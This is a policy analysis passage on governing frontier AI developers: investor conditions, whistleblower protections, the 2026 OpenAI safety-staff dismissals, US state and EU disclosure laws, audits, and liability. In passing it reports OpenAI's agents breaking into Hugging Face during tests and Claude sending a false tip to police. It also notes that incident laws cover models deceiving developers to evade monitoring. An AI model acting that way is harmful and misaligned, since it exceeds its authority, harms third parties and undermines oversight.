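Investors could make their funding conditional on safety. A contract might require a developer to complete certain tests before every release, or to let an outside evaluator report to the board. Adekoya suggests linking funding to safety milestones, but found that few venture firms had a public AI safety policy.

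Two past deals came close to an investor making oversight a condition of funding. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Because this was a grant to a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy gave up no profit by asking for influence. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made it agree to create an ethics board, but that condition came from the company receiving the money. Most funding contracts are private, so two examples can't show how common such terms are. The known conditions on Google's and Amazon's recent funding for Anthropic concern revenue and computing capacity.

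Safety terms are likely to be rare, partly because an investor who demands them can lose the deal. The diversified fund in the earlier example would gain $35 million if the developer delayed its model, but it might also expect to earn $200 million from a new investment in the company.

If the fund invests without conditions, it expects to earn $200 million. If it insists on the delay and the developer agrees, it gains $235 million. If the developer takes another investor's money instead, it gains nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the developer agrees. Insisting is worthwhile only if

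235*p* > 200, which means *p* must be above about 85%.

A developer is far less likely to agree to an investor's demand when many others want the same shares, as they did at Anthropic's listing. A fund with no other investments would lose $15 million from the delay, so it would not insist even if the developer were certain to agree.

Investors' checks before they invest have the same weakness. Theranos failed many venture capitalists' checks but still raised its money from people who asked for less information. Such checks protect the public only if the company can't easily raise the money elsewhere or the investor tells others what it found.

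Large funds could solve part of this problem by acting together. If the developer could not raise enough without them, *p* would approach 100%. But each fund would be tempted to leave the group, because it could invest without conditions and still benefit if the others won a delay. Such groups can be fragile. Amid political and legal pressure in early 2024, several of the largest American asset managers left or reduced their role in Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses companies to cut emissions.

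Investors can ask for information more easily than they can ask for a delay. In 2023, Norway's sovereign wealth fund published its expectations on responsible AI, which say that boards should oversee the risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors to ask every developer who can stop a release, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Funds would publish which companies had answered and vote accordingly. Those votes could not win at a founder-controlled company, so the main effect would be on its reputation and cost of capital.

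### What employees can say

Employees are often the first to see a danger, but they can lose their jobs or money if they speak about it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them.

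The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to punish criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. By July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees were willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier* by name, so speaking out had apparently become less frightening, at least in a large group.

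Companies had also written down some protections. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its safety framework to give staff an anonymous way to report violations, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the framework. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports, because they are independent of management but can see confidential information.

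A reporting channel achieves little if executives ignore what comes through it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to Altman in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives state that two employees warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule, an account the lawmakers took from The New York Times. If it is accurate, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of a specific warning about the kind of failure that followed.

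### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it would keep its promise to give outside evaluators more access.

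The three answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. Their accounts differ in detail:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the rules as they then stood |
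| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and senior people supported the work |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

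OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The setting would have made it harder for the company to see what they had shared, but many people use it for ordinary privacy, and using it does not prove that they shared secrets.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the safety researchers it fired are right. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons. The company may have had to protect confidential information, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. But Korbak says OpenAI did not give him its reasons in writing either.

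The dismissals could discourage safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak and colleagues write that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while they worked on it. Staff who don't know which conversations with evaluators could get them fired will probably talk to them less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules for talking to evaluators, giving dismissed safety staff written reasons, and letting its Safety and Security Committee review disputed cases. Management would have to agree to all of this, and the committee would need to see the evidence directly.

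The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. A promise that covered every secret would be too broad, since it would also protect a safety researcher who leaked details that help attackers. A narrower promise could protect reports to the board, regulators and approved evaluators.

### Publishing who can say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish a governance map, a register of important decisions, and the building and checking times mentioned earlier. A developer could publish all three without its competitors' agreement.

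| Publication | What it contains | What an outsider would learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance map | Who can stop a large training run, a release, or agents working outside a closed test environment; who can override them; and who must hear about the override | Whether anyone can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes |
| Decision register | Who made each important decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand, and what happened afterwards | Whether objections ever change a decision |
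| Building and checking times | The time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team needed for a review defined in advance | Whether checks are falling behind development |

A governance map would show whether a disputed release at Anthropic has to go to the board, but it would show only formal powers. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask each company to show that someone has used or tested its power to stop a release, or to admit that nobody has.

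The register would reveal more about practice. Suppose Larkfield, the invented start-up, records 40 important decisions in a year, of which staff challenge 12 and management changes three as a result. Outsiders would learn that objections sometimes work, which a count of cancelled releases would not show. If management changed none, outsiders would have reason to ask why. Larkfield could improve its figures by recording trivial objections it was happy to accept, so someone independent would have to check a sample.

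The public would see only a summary of each decision. The evidence and the names of staff who objected would go to an independent supervisor, so that junior employees could object without fear. No such supervisor exists yet, so for now the company would keep the records itself, and outsiders would have to trust its summary.

Build and review times are most useful when a developer also says in advance which checks it must finish before it starts the next model. If Larkfield takes two months to build each model but three months to review it, the next model will be ready before the review of the last one ends, and unresolved problems could accumulate across models. The times alone would not show whether a review was good, because a slow review can still miss a serious flaw.

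Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposal with fifty older practices, from football refereeing to product recalls, but acknowledge that these offer principles rather than proof. Three of the researchers also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they could benefit if developers adopted the idea. The group expects most companies to publish something fluent that nobody can check. It also concedes that if customers and investors don't ask for better answers, the first developer to provide them will bear the burden and gain nothing, and only a law could make the others follow.

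## What do laws on disclosure, audits, whistleblowing and liability require?

A developer that publishes more or tests longer than its rivals bears costs that they avoid. A law can impose those costs on all of them. In the earlier example, a developer that delayed a model on its own lost more than it saved, but waiting was worthwhile when its main rival also delayed. A rule that delayed both companies would therefore make waiting worthwhile for each.

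Law can also make silence expensive. In the disclosure model described earlier, publishing cost a developer 10 points, and developers with safety scores below 20 stayed silent. If silence also brings a fine worth *F* points, a developer with a score of *t* is indifferent when

*t* − 10 = *t*/2 − *F*, which gives *t* = 20 − 2*F*.

A fine worth 10 points would make every developer publish. A fine worth one point would only lower the threshold from 20 to 18.

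Employees who report a danger risk their jobs for a benefit that mostly goes to strangers. A law can reduce that risk by letting them sue an employer that punishes them.

### Three American states and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for general-purpose models, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. The details of the state laws below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (an unofficial copy of the law), the New York State Senate's bill text (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Those of the EU rules come from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

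| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; the law presumes that extra safety duties apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to reduce risk |
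| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year | Under the code, outside experts evaluate models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage severe risks; an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act | As in California | Under the code, no retaliation for informing authorities |
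| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about 0.0015% of its annual revenue, compared with 0.2% for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum fine, set out in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), would cost Anthropic about $2 billion, or about 3% of its annual revenue at the same rate.

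Both California and New York had considered much larger fines. A California Legislature bill analysis lists late changes that cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. New York reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California also dropped a plan for yearly outside audits, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had set to begin in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

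Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer that already publishes a safety framework has a reason to want its competitors to do the same, and it gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does.

Besides any fines, a lawsuit by a state attorney general would worry customers and could lead to claims under securities law. But only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so nobody else can enforce the law if the state loses interest in it. EU officials have stronger powers, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since August they have been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for their own tests and order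 a developer to reduce its risks. They may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### What the reporting duties leave out

The three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

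Because nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how dangerous their behaviour looked. The European code is clearer, because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that a developer must report within five days. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not have been reportable in any of the three states.

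The public will see little of what developers report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. The EU relies even more on officials. They receive each model report in full, while the public gets a summary only if it would help assess or reduce a risk. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists a further exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than ones already assessed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the summaries as a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework at all.

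California's special protection for whistleblowers is strong for the people it covers. An employee need only show that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only staff who work on severe risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even covered staff are protected only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Contact between METR and one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 was part of the dispute over the dismissals.

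New York and Illinois also require developers to disclose their owners. Under New York's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company must tell the state about everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company must name only those with at least 50%. Anthropic would therefore have had to name Amazon and Google before its share sale but not afterwards, although stock market filings name them anyway. The rule covers ownership and does not mention votes, so filings could also omit Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX with a stake of about 42%. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

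### The White House Accord and the Federal Trade Commission

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

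The accord covers OpenAI, Anthropic and their main American competitors, so none of them has to pay for an audit while the others don't. It also brings in auditors a year before Illinois requires them. However, the companies are supposed to hire those auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards, and a company that hires late faces no fine. It might lose the administration's goodwill, which matters if it sells to the government, but that depends on who is in office and how much they care.

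A company that breaks a public promise can still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

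The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It would be easy to accuse a developer of deception if it advertised tests it had never run, but much harder if it published nothing about its tests. Unfairness covers substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh, so the FTC could act against a dangerous model even if its developer had described it honestly.

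For a first offence under these general rules, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. It seeks an order restricting the company's conduct, and fines the company if it breaks the order. Facebook agreed to an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that order. Even without a new law, a similar settlement with an AI developer could require outside assessments of the developer's safeguards for many years.

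### Does compulsory disclosure make anything safer?

Some of the most relevant evidence on disclosure laws comes from American mines. Since 2010, listed companies have had to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. The government already published the same records online, so the law mainly brought them to investors' attention. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett) found that, relative to mines whose owners were not listed, violations at these mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. Investors may therefore put useful pressure on a company when they can see the harm, even if preventing it slows the work slightly.

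Disclosure can also help where customers have no alternative supplier. From 1998, American water companies had to give customers a yearly report on water quality, and the larger ones had to mail it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found in 2008 that the larger ones reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers could not switch, so complaints or embarrassment probably caused the reductions.

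One favorable study is not enough to show that a disclosure rule works, as research on restaurant hygiene grades illustrates. Los Angeles County made restaurants display the grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie linked them to a fall of about 20% in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region had distorted the comparison, and they saw no clear effect of the grades on illness.

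In all three cases, companies had to disclose results measured against a common standard. The AI laws require each developer to summarise the tests in its own framework, so a developer that plans few tests has little to report. The evidence from mines and water therefore supports incident reports more than safety frameworks.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

An outside audit could check a developer's account, but the auditor has a reason to please whoever pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

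The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

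Illinois is the first American state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's law prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

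These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch the next year. That was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. Illinois could copy the experiment by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so collecting the money would be easier than finding enough qualified auditors who have never worked for the developers.

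Unlike a smoke measurement, the result of an AI company's audit also depends on what the company promised. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which chiefly requires it to publish a framework and follow it. An honest auditor could therefore certify a developer that kept very weak promises.

### Liability, insurance and licensed verifiers

Liability would shift more of the cost of an accident to the developer, which disclosure does not do. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that developers pay for some kinds of harm even if they took reasonable care. Victims would then not have to prove which test a company should have run.

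Ordinary compensation can't deter the worst accidents, because a company can lose only what it has. In the delay example, the disaster destroyed the $100 billion developer anyway, so making it liable for the other $1,000 billion would not change its decision. Weil therefore suggests adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company ran the risk of a much larger one.

Suppose the early release also carries a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and waiting would halve that chance. Waiting still costs the company a net $1.5 billion. If *D* is the total damages for the smaller accident, the company will wait only when

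0.05*D* > $1.5 billion, so *D* must exceed $30 billion.

That is 300 times the harm. The US Supreme Court has indicated that the Constitution should rarely allow punitive damages to reach ten times the compensation, and a state legislature can't simply set that aside. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the total would be $1 billion, and waiting would save the company an expected $50 million. Liability would not change this decision, though it could change one where the expected gains and losses were nearly equal.

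Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is some money to pay victims, and insurers could charge careless developers more. The researcher Cristian Trout has pointed to American nuclear power as a precedent. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the industry created its own body to inspect plants. AI developers in a similar pool would want to know which safety measures their competitors had skipped.

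The main objection is that a $16 billion pool would cover 1.6% of the harm in the example, and the nuclear law limits what operators owe beyond it. A similar limit for AI would leave victims or taxpayers with most of the cost of a catastrophe. Insurers also have almost no record of serious AI accidents to base premiums on, so they might charge careful and careless developers much the same.

*Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes private verifiers that would concentrate on preventing accidents. The government would set a level of safety and license companies to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, and the government would withdraw the licence of any verifier whose clients had poor safety results. Verifiers could pay technical experts more than a public agency can, and they would compete to find cheaper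 tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the verifiers' customers.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed voluntary certification of AI developers by designated bodies. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would weaken liability if the certifier was wrong.

Gujarat's experience suggests the strongest objection to private verifiers, which is that they may compete to be lenient if developers choose who oversees them. The government might not notice until after a disaster, because catastrophes are too rare for it to compare verifiers' records within a few years, as it could with common accidents. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that is supposed to make verifiers efficient.

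### Objections to the disclosure laws

Critics of disclosure laws fear that companies will produce more paperwork without making anything safer. A second experiment in Gujarat, published by Duflo and colleagues in 2018, supports this concern. The regulator inspected some factories about twice as often as before, yet their average pollution hardly fell. It had already been targeting its own inspections at the worst polluters, and most of the extra visits led to no serious penalty. Reports to an office that seldom acts could have as little effect. Supporters can reply that documents make later enforcement possible. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith.

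Developers also worry about revealing secrets. California, New York and Illinois let them remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they explain the type of information removed and keep the original for five years. In Illinois, developers can also require auditors to read documents on site and can restrict their note-taking. These protections are broad enough that a company could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret and withhold it. An auditor who sees the original could catch this in Illinois, but California and New York don't require an auditor.

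The laws place a modest burden on small companies. They exclude businesses that only use or build on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts about a model and report serious incidents, and the state laws' main fines do not apply to it. This threshold may exempt too much, because a start-up with several billion dollars of funding and no product could train an extremely capable model without publishing a safety framework. The EU avoids this problem by basing its rules on the model instead of the company's revenue, and its code simplifies some management duties for smaller firms.

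The states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Failing to pause could break the law if the framework says "we will pause", but probably not if it says "we will consider pausing". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and the potential fine was trivial, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law caused the change.

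The three states' laws make it harder for developers to weaken a promise quietly. A large developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. Zhu found that companies have often left such changes out of their own accounts, so this duty would add information if the states enforced it. But none of the three states sets a minimum for what a framework must promise. The EU goes further by requiring developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers, regardless of their own policies.
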